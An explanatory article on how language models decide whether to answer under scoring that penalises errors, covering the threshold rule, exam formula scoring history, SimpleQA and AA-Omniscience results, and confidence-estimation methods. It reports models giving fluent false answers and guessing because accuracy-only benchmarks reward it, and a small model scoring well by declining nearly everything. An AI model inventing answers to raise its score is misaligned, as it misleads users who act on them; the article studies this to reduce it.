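# Selective answering by language models under penalised scoring, and whether it amounts to knowledge

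## When is an answer worth giving if errors cost points?

Selective answering means answering some questions and declining others, depending on how likely the answer is to be right. Students do it in exams that deduct points for mistakes. Language models face the same choice whenever someone asks them for a fact, and they often give a specific, fluent but false answer when "I don't know" would have served the user better. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. One proposed remedy is to mark models the way those exams mark students, with a point for a correct answer, nothing for a declined one and a deduction for a wrong one.

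Penalised scoring raises questions in both machine learning and epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with belief and knowledge. In machine learning, the practical problem is how a system can estimate its chance of being right and use that estimate to decide whether to answer. Epistemologists ask whether someone who answers because the odds are good enough believes the answer, knows it, or is merely betting on it. Both fields use a threshold that depends on how serious an error would be.

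In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt asked for the day and month only if the model knew them. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Each attempt could have produced a correct date, a wrong date, or an abstention, which is a reply that declines to answer.

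Ordinary accuracy scoring gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A date picked at random has about one chance in 365 of being right, so a system built to maximise accuracy should always name a date. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that differ only in what they do when uncertain. Model B, which always guesses, scores higher than Model A, which admits its uncertainty.

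### The threshold

Now let a wrong answer cost L points, where L is the penalty, while a correct answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. Call the chance that the answer is correct p. The chance that it is wrong is then 1 − p, and over many questions of this sort the average return from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p − (1 − p)L.

Abstaining returns exactly 0, so answering pays when p − (1 − p)L is greater than 0. Multiplying out gives p(1 + L) > L, and dividing by 1 + L gives the rule:

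answer when p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

When p equals the threshold t, answering and abstaining earn the same score on average. In terms of odds, answering is worthwhile when p/(1 − p) > L. With a penalty of 3, an answer has to be more than three times as likely to be right as wrong.

A penalty of 0 gives a threshold of 0, as in the accuracy test. A penalty of 1 gives 0.5, 3 gives 0.75 and 9 gives 0.9. The threshold approaches 1 as the penalty grows but never reaches it, so no finite penalty requires a model to be certain before answering.

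The algebra doesn't determine how large L should be. In a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the same four researchers (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. They also observe that OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Every penalty greater than 0 fits that ranking, including one so small that wild guessing still scores better on average than abstaining. They suggest the open rubric, a test question that states in the prompt how errors and abstentions are scored.

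Test designers write the rule in several equivalent ways. One scores a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer as (1, 0, −L). Adding L to all three scores gives (1 + L, L, 0), and dividing by 1 + L then gives (1, t, 0), which has no deductions but gives partial credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues used this version because they found its incentive easier to grasp: if abstaining earns 75% of a point, it makes sense to answer only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct. Subtracting t from all three scores gives (1 − t, 0, −t), which makes the expected return from answering p − t. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a model with this form. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85.

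If a correct answer earns c points, an abstention a and a wrong answer w, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above (a − w)/(c − w). Adding a constant to all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change this threshold. Anyone who wants the highest expected score should make the same decisions under all schemes with the same threshold.

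### Five questions

Suppose a system faces five questions and its chances of answering them correctly are 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10. At a penalty of 3, the expected returns from answering are:

- 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80
- 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20
- 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60
- 0.40 − 0.60 × 3 = −1.40
- 0.10 − 0.90 × 3 = −2.60

The threshold is 0.75, so the system should answer the 0.95 and 0.80 questions and decline the rest, for an expected total of 1.0. Answering all five would give an expected total of −3.6, which is worse than the 0 it would score by answering none.

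Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, here two out of five, or 40%. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The expected number of errors in the two answers is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so the expected selective risk is 12.5%. The next table repeats the calculation for the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues used in their tests.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Coverage under the rule | Expected selective risk | Expected score under the rule | Expected score for answering everything |
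|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 43% | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 22% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 40% | 12.5% | 1.0 | −3.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 20% | 5% | 0.5 | −16.5 |

Only the penalty changes from row to row, while the system's knowledge stays the same. As the penalty L rises, the error rate falls, but the system answers fewer questions, and even a perfect follower of the rule scores lower. The gap between the last two columns grows much faster than the rule-follower's score shrinks. At L = 9, nearly all of the lost points come from four answers that would have been worth giving under plain accuracy scoring.

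Terven and colleagues combine the measures in one identity: in their form of the scoring, the average score per question equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − t). So a system earns a positive total only if the proportion of its answers that are correct exceeds the threshold. This is a useful check on a set of results, but it is weaker than the rule itself, which applies the threshold to each answer separately. Suppose the system in the example answers the first three questions at L = 3. Its average chance of being right on them is 0.78, which exceeds 0.75, and its expected total is 0.4. It would still do better to decline the third question, which would raise the expected total to 1. The average exceeds the threshold only because the first two answers are safe enough to offset the third.

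### When the estimate is wrong

The example took the chances as given, but a real system has to estimate them. Kalai's birthday is a fixed date, so any particular reply is either right or wrong, and it is less obvious what a probability p of being right means. It can be read as a frequency, which is the share of correct answers over many questions on which the system is in a similar position, or as a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A person sitting an exam acts on a credence, but their marks depend on the frequency. Whether a language model has credences in the full sense is debatable, so a more neutral term is "confidence signal", which means any number that someone reads from a model and uses as an estimate of its chance of being right.

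A model's confidence signal may be 0.9 on a batch of questions of which it gets only 60% right. At a penalty of 3, the threshold is 0.75, so the model answers. Its confidence implies a gain of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points per question, but its actual average score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Over a hundred such questions, it earns 60 points and loses 120, finishing 60 points behind a model that answered none.

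At a penalty of 1, the same overconfidence loses no points, because 0.6 and 0.9 are both above 0.5 and the model should answer either way. A bad estimate lowers the score only when it and the true chance are on opposite sides of the threshold t. The average loss per question is then (1 + L) times the distance between the true chance and t. An underconfident model with a signal of 0.6 and a true chance of 0.9 would decline at L = 3 and forgo an average of 0.6 points per question, the same amount the overconfident model loses. Its mistakes are harder to notice because they are missing answers rather than false ones.

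Calibration and discrimination are separate qualities of a confidence signal. A signal is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues trace the strict definition to the statistician A. P. Dawid, who had weather forecasters in mind. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster gives. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. Terven and colleagues report the usual measure, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher signal than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A signal that carries no information scores 0.5.

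The five questions show that a model can be calibrated without being able to rank questions by its chance of answering correctly, and can rank them without being calibrated. The average chance across the five is 0.57. A model that assigned 0.57 to every question would be calibrated, since 57% of its answers would be right in the long run, but it could not tell the questions apart. At L = 1 it would answer all five for an expected score of 0.7, compared with 1.7 for the rule using the true chances. At L = 3 it would answer none. Another model might assign 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.91 to the same questions, ranking them perfectly but with probabilities far too high on average. At L = 9 it would answer all five, for an expected score of −16.5.

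The second failure is much easier to fix. Someone can test the model on questions with known answers, find that a signal of 0.98 really means about 0.80, and adjust for it. This doesn't work for the constant 0.57, because replacing it with another number still gives every question the same signal, whether it is easy or nearly impossible for the model.

### Where the rule came from

Multiple-choice tests spread through American schools in the 1910s and 1920s, and critics immediately complained that pupils could gain marks by guessing. Test-makers responded by deducting marks for errors. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023) reviewed 258 sources in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* and found 21 ways of scoring such questions. In 1920 McCall proposed scoring two-option questions as right answers minus wrong answers, which is a penalty of 1. In 1923 Wood described a penalty of 3. Staffelbach's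 1930 scheme, also for two-option questions, gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.7 for an omission and −1 for an error. Under the general formula, its threshold is (0.7 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.85, which is severe for a true-false quiz.

The version that lasted is Holzinger's from 1924, which deducts 1/(k − 1) points for an error on a question with k options. A blind guess is right with chance 1/k and wrong with chance (k − 1)/k, so its expected value is

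1/k − (k − 1)/k × 1/(k − 1) = 1/k − 1/k = 0.

With the Holzinger penalty, L = 1/(k − 1), the threshold t is 1/k, the success rate of a blind guess. Lindquist in 1951 gave 1/k of a point for an omission and deducted nothing for a wrong answer, and Guilford in 1954 gave (k − 1)/k for a correct answer and −1/k for a wrong one. These are the three equivalent scorings again, with t = 1/k. For the birthday question, which has 365 possible dates, the Holzinger penalty would be 1/364 of a point. With any larger penalty, a blind guess would lose points on average.

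*Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988), a teaching module for people who design exams, explains that the original reasoning behind the formula assumed an examinee either knew an answer or guessed at random among all the options. On many questions, most examinees are somewhere in between, and guessing then raises their expected score despite the deduction. Frary's example has 15 questions with four options each, and an examinee who can rule out one option every time. Guessing among the other three yields 5 right and 10 wrong on average, for a score of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points more than leaving them blank. In the terms used above, the chance is 1/3 and the threshold is 1/4. The formula also cannot remove luck from the result, so a very lucky guesser still gets a very high score. Knowledge, provisionally defined, is at least true belief that is not right by luck, and the score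 does not distinguish a correct guess from a correct answer that the examinee knew.

For years examiners nevertheless told students not to guess if they were unsure. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that students who ignored this advice would tend to outscore equally able students who followed it. Massengill and Shuford had already worked out the appropriate strategy under six common scoring procedures in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing* (1966). In *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993), Budescu and Bar-Hillel concluded more generally that, under the standard formula, answering is never worse than omitting for someone who wants the highest expected score. This is because the threshold for answering a question with k options is a probability of 1/k, and the most likely option always has at least that probability, however little the examinee knows.

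People often skip questions they would do better to answer. Frary reports surveys in which examinees wrongly believed that random guessing would lower their score, and studies in which people who went back to questions they had skipped got more of them right than chance would predict. Budescu and Bar-Hillel add that test takers have motives besides the expected score and misjudge their own uncertainty, which makes good instructions very hard to write. They recommend dropping the penalty and counting right answers. Later work with formal models supports this recommendation. In *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, Budescu and Bo (2015) combined a standard model of test performance with prospect theory, a psychological account in which losses weigh more than equal gains. They found that any penalty harms test takers too much, especially those who dislike risk and losses.

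Guessing can also lose points when an examinee is misinformed, because they may rule out the correct option and guess confidently among the wrong ones. Frary notes that the timid student does better in that case. This doesn't contradict Budescu and Bar-Hillel, whose result concerns the probabilities that the examinee holds. The misinformed student's credence is well above 1/k, but these guesses are never right. Models lose points through the same kind of overconfidence.

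The three scorings are also not always equivalent when people take the test. According to *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules*, which combines a model of students' decisions with a field experiment, penalising errors and rewarding omissions are equivalent only for people who are neutral towards risk. Framing matters too. In three experiments, Bereby-Meyer, Meyer and Flascher (2002), in *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, found that people guessed more when the scoring presented outcomes as potential losses. Balart, Ezquerra and Hernandez-Arenaz (2022), in *Framing effects on risk-taking behavior*, found in a field experiment that a loss framing on multiple-choice tests reduced unanswered questions by 18–20%. Scores did not rise, contrary to the prediction of the researchers' theory.

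Much of the exam literature advises against penalties, and Kanzow and colleagues also favour plain right-or-wrong marking, while researchers on language models are now arguing for penalties. They disagree less than they seem to, because exams and model tests have different purposes. An exam is meant to measure what a student knows, and the student's willingness to risk a deduction distorts that measurement. A wrong exam answer misleads nobody, but someone may act on a model's wrong answer, so a test of a model should also measure whether it declines at the right moment. The psychometricians' objection still applies to models in one respect, because a penalised score combines what a system knows with how well it judges its own chances, and a low score doesn't show which was at fault.

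Engineers reached the same threshold by studying machines that sort patterns into classes, such as readers of printed characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a machine that can refuse to classify, or "reject", an input. The aim is to minimise expected loss, where an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a smaller loss, d. The expected loss from classifying is 1 − p, so the machine should reject when 1 − p is greater than d. This is the points rule with t = 1 − d, or d = 1/(1 + L). At a penalty of 3, the loss from a rejection is a quarter of the loss from an error.

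Chow's rule is optimal when the machine has the true probabilities. In practice, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes, a designer can use estimated probabilities instead, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate they are. Terven and colleagues similarly note that a scoring rule gives a language model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model's estimate of its probability of success is accurate.

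## How do current models score on tests that penalise errors?

Most of the tests that developers use to compare language models count only correct answers, so an error scores the same as an abstention. Guessing is then a dominant strategy, which means it never scores lower than abstaining, whatever the correct answer is, and sometimes scores higher. Kalai and colleagues give a short proof of this. An abstention always earns 0. At least one of the plausible answers earns 1, so the model must give at least one of them some chance of being correct, and that answer has an expected score above 0. The proof holds for any beliefs the model might have, accurate or not.

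This matters mainly because developers use scores to choose training data, training methods and the version they release. A change that makes a model admit ignorance more often tends to lower its accuracy, so the change appears to make the model worse.

### What the popular benchmarks reward

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed the scoring on four leaderboards, the public tables that rank models. Nine of the ten benchmarks on these leaderboards give an abstention no credit or almost none. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option. Omni-MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR and the hardest level of MATH, which test mathematics and reasoning, count only correct answers. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, and an abstention is unlikely to satisfy them. SWE-bench contains 2,294 programming problems from real projects and gives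 a faulty repair the same mark as an admission that the model has no repair. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields, also uses plain accuracy as its main score.

The exception is WildBench, in which other language models rate replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. So a model may still do better by inventing an answer than by admitting it doesn't know.

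The survey covers only the most prominent tables. HELM, the project behind one of the four leaderboards, also runs a bias test in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but a model can be calibrated without withholding its wrong answers. For example, a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 0.

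Accuracy can favour the less reliable of two models. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. The older model had the higher accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. Deducting a tenth of a point for each error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

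The researchers then added a line to the prompt saying that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now declined just 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower because it declined more questions, not because it knew less. Answering about another 62% of the questions added only about 6 percentage points of correct answers, or fewer than one in ten, so GPT-5-mini had been right to decline them under almost any penalty. But even the answers it gave under the original prompt were wrong more often than right, so at a penalty of 1 it would have scored slightly below 0.

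Marking helps to explain why models keep guessing, but Kalai and colleagues trace the false answers to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but it cannot work out a person's birthday that it has never read. The researchers use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how often the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors and plenty of abstentions. This problem does not arise with country capitals, which appear many times. The errors are unavoidable only for a model whose probabilities match the text it learned from. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make none,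 but it would be useless at predicting text. Later training can teach a model to abstain, and how often it does so depends partly on the scores that developers aim for.

### Four models with and without a stated rubric

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all of SimpleQA. The notes accompanying the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 where the paper lists GPT-5. The researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs, so they don't present the results as a fair ranking of the models.

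In one condition, which the researchers call a closed rubric, the models saw only the question. In the other, the prompt stated what fraction of a point an abstention would earn, with fractions equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Another model, GPT-4.1, marked each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The researchers ran each condition with and without a consistency check. In the check, the model answers the question twice independently, then sees the question with both answers and judges whether they are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. A model that is guessing will often give a different answer the second time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. When the stated penalty is 0, the prompt forbids abstaining, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead.

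The table shows the average score per question. The researchers collected the closed-rubric answers once and rescored them for each penalty, so the closed-rubric scores at penalties of 3 and 9 can be calculated from the published scores at 0 and 1, accurate to about a tenth of a point.

| Model | Check | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Closed, L = 3 | Closed, L = 9 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
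|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 0.71 | 0.43 | −0.1 | −1.8 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | no | 0.49 | 0.05 | −0.8 | −3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | no | 0.49 | 0.02 | −0.9 | −3.7 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 0.37 | 0.07 | −0.5 | −2.3 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
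| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | −0.3 | −1.5 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Under a closed rubric, the difference between the scores at L = 0 and L = 1 is the share of questions the model got wrong. That share was 28% for Gemini 3 Pro without the check and 9% with it. The check also removed about two thirds of GPT-5's and Grok 4's errors, and a third of Claude's. But it lowered the accuracy of all four models, by 13 percentage points for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

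With the rubric stated, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check. The evidence is weaker at a penalty of 0, where the check means choosing between two answers and never abstaining. The gain of one or two percentage points there comes from a second attempt at the question, so it doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

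Stating the rubric helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 0.03 and Grok 4's by 0.20. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored higher with only the check than with only the rubric, while Grok 4 and Claude scored about the same either way. A second attempt gives a model some information about which of its answers are wrong, which knowing the penalty does not.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below 0 without the check, even though the prompt stated the rubric, so each would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but too many of their remaining answers were wrong. To score above 0, a model must get more than 75% of its answers right at a penalty of 3, and more than 90% at a penalty of 9.

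In the closed-rubric results, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the questions right and 28% wrong, so about 72% of its answers were right. To break even without losing any correct answers, it had to reduce its errors to about 24% of questions at a penalty of 3 and to 8% at a penalty of 9. GPT-5, with 49% right and 44% wrong, had to reduce its errors to 16% and about 5% respectively. In practice, a model that abstains more also loses some correct answers, which makes breaking even harder.

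Kalai and colleagues describe these results as strong overconfidence. A model that estimated its chances accurately and followed the threshold rule would not lose points on average. A negative total therefore shows that something went wrong, but not whether the model overestimated its chances or estimated them reasonably and answered anyway. A test can distinguish the two only if it records the model's confidence on each question.

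### AA-Omniscience

People rarely state a penalty when they ask a chatbot a question, and Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, which falls between open and closed rubrics. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models must answer from memory, without search or other tools. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

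The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

Partially correct answers and abstentions add nothing to the numerator but count in the denominator. The index therefore uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, which makes the confidence threshold for answering 50%, and a model that always abstains scores 0.

Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which is

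incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + declined).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined, while selective risk divides the wrong answers by the number of answers the model gave. The two can differ greatly, and a reader could easily mistake the hallucination rate for the chance that an answer is false.

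At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but scored lower than Claude because they gave more wrong answers. The table below shows four launch results and two from the current version, which uses different questions. Artificial Analysis published two of the figures in each row, and the others are calculated from the formulas, with some rounding. The last column is selective risk, excluding partially correct answers.

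| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partially correct | Index | "Hallucination rate" | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *November 2025* | | | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 49% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0 | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% | 56% |
| *Version 1.1, October 2026* | | | | | | |
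| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% | 24% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, answered far fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 but had a higher index. Both models were wrong on slightly more than half of the questions they answered, so both lost points on an average answer, and Haiku lost fewer because it answered less often. Its much lower hallucination rate, 26% against GPT-5's 81%, therefore doesn't mean that the answers it gave were much more reliable.

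The models' ranking also depends on the penalty. A model that declined every question would have come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues consider a limitation of the index. They suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for an error, in which case GPT-5 would have scored about 14 and Haiku about 5. The smaller penalty lowers the confidence threshold for answering to one third, so whether it is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does where the model is used.

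Artificial Analysis did not tell the models the threshold. Its prompt for the original version told them to say so if they didn't know the answer or needed more context or tools, because this was better than answering incorrectly. The prompt didn't mention points, so, like OpenAI's guidance, it left the size of the penalty unspecified. A model that answers when it is 40% sure doesn't violate the prompt, but it loses an average of 0.2 points each time. The index therefore measures both a model's knowledge and its caution when encouraged to abstain, but doesn't test whether it can apply a particular threshold.

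A model can also rank first by knowing more, without becoming less ready to guess. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, the same as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still took first place from Claude 4.1 Opus. At that rate, a model has to answer more than 49% of the questions correctly to beat an index of 4.8, and no model at the launch had an accuracy above 39%.

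Scores have risen a great deal since then. On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score (the current name for the index) of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Version 1.1, which dates from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original, and scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

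Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but came third. Gemini 4 Carbon won by declining more often. It answered about 59% of all questions correctly and only about 5% incorrectly, while Fable answered about 22% incorrectly. Rescoring the same answers with a penalty below about half a point would put Fable in the lead. At a penalty of 3, Carbon would have about 45 points per hundred questions and Fable about 2. At 9, Carbon would have about 18, still more than the zero it would get by declining every question, and Fable would have about −130. Fable might decline more if the prompt told it that it would lose 9 points for each error.

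The ranking by hallucination rate is different again. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in the same version, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three. With so few errors, it must have answered at most about half of the questions correctly, or it would have ranked in the top three.

Before the change of version, the lowest hallucination rate belonged to a far smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, which Artificial Analysis listed at 1% in September 2026. It has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned), which is tiny by current standards. Among the models whose size is public, Jackson and colleagues had found that larger ones tend to get more answers right but don't consistently have lower hallucination rates. A model as small as MiniCPM5-1B can't hold many of the specialist facts that the test asks for. If it had tried to answer, it would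 have been wrong most of the time, so a rate of 1% means that it declined nearly every question. Declining every question would give a rate of 0%.

The net score is harder to top by declining to answer, since a program that never answers gets 0 and the leading models now score far above that. When AA-Omniscience appeared, Artificial Analysis' more prominent ranking, the general Intelligence Index, combined ten other evaluations. Version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine, including AA-Omniscience v1.1, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This is part of what Kalai and colleagues asked for, although they wanted developers to add stated penalties to the benchmarks they already use, so that a model would be told the penalty for a wrong answer before it answered or abstained.

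## How does a model estimate whether it is right?

The threshold rule compares a probability with t, but a language model normally replies only with text. Researchers can still estimate the model's confidence by using the numbers it computes when generating text, asking it a further question, or repeating the original question and comparing the replies. These methods differ in how much computation and access to the model they need, and each misses certain errors.

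### The probability of the words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

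The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so a full sentence looks less certain than a single word with the same content. The usual correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is equivalent to taking their geometric mean. Here that is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. At a penalty of 1, the product is below the threshold for answering and the geometric mean is above it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that the correction has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification.

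This signal takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities, but outsiders can use it only if the developer reveals them. Its main fault is that it mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. For example, the probability of a single answer is split among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because the whole answer is a single letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest was well calibrated on a wide range of these questions. However, replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

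### Asking the model

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(True), a method in which the model judges its own finished answer. A new prompt shows the question and the proposed answer, followed by the options (A) True and (B) False. The probability that the model assigns to A serves as its estimate that the answer is right. Because the choice is between two letters, this probability is not split among different wordings of the same answer.

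Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and the gap grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, P(True) was typically close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Twenty examples made its calibration reasonably good. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. Computing P(True) takes at least one extra query, and a good estimate also requires several attempts and some labelled examples.

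A model judging its own answer is typically too lenient, since it already found that answer likely enough to write. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when the answers came from small models than when they came from large ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are also significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

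P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the estimated probability that a model will answer a question correctly, made before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues attached a small classifier to the model and trained both on questions that the model had attempted thirty times. If 20 attempts were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The classifier thus learned to predict how often the model succeeds. This training requires many labelled questions, but afterwards the estimate takes little compute, and a system can decline a question before generating an answer.

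P(IK) discriminates less well on tasks it was not trained on. The measure of discrimination described earlier is usually called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A classifier trained only on trivia questions from TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, the same classifier reached only 0.606 and gave low estimates throughout. Adding LAMBADA and other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC on LAMBADA to 0.853.

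The researcher Owain Evans pointed out that P(IK) can be high even when a model is guessing. If the task is to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks integers at random will be right about 75% of the time, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75. That value is correct for deciding whether to answer, but it is hardly evidence that the model knows something.

A third option is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few tokens. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that, in models trained on human preferences, stated percentages were often better calibrated than token probabilities. On hard questions, though, they can be far too high. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models released in 2025 for their confidence on questions from Humanity's Last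 Exam, using prompts that stated penalties of 10 or more. Average confidence ranged from 51% for GPT-5-nano to 94% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. For every model, stated confidence and accuracy differed by an average of at least 47 percentage points.

Stated confidence also tends to bunch near the top of the scale. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found this in twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. If nearly every answer comes with a confidence close to 100%, the numbers are little help in choosing which answers to withhold.

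### Asking the same question again

A model can draw each token at random according to its probability instead of always choosing the most probable one, so repeated attempts can produce different replies. If the replies agree in meaning, the model's distribution is concentrated on one answer. Kalai and colleagues used a version of this consistency check with two attempts.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed, measures how widely the meanings are spread. Their method first draws about ten replies to the question. A second language model then compares the replies and puts two in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. The last step computes the entropy of the groups:

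SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of meaning c. The main version obtains P(c) by adding up the probabilities of the replies in a group and rescaling the totals to sum to 1. A simpler version, which needs only the text, uses the share of replies in each group and performs about as well.

One of their example questions is the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The correct answer is a mutated protein, KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes gives KRAS G12D instead. Suppose that ten replies fall into three meanings as follows:

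| Meaning | Replies | P(c) | −P(c) ln P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
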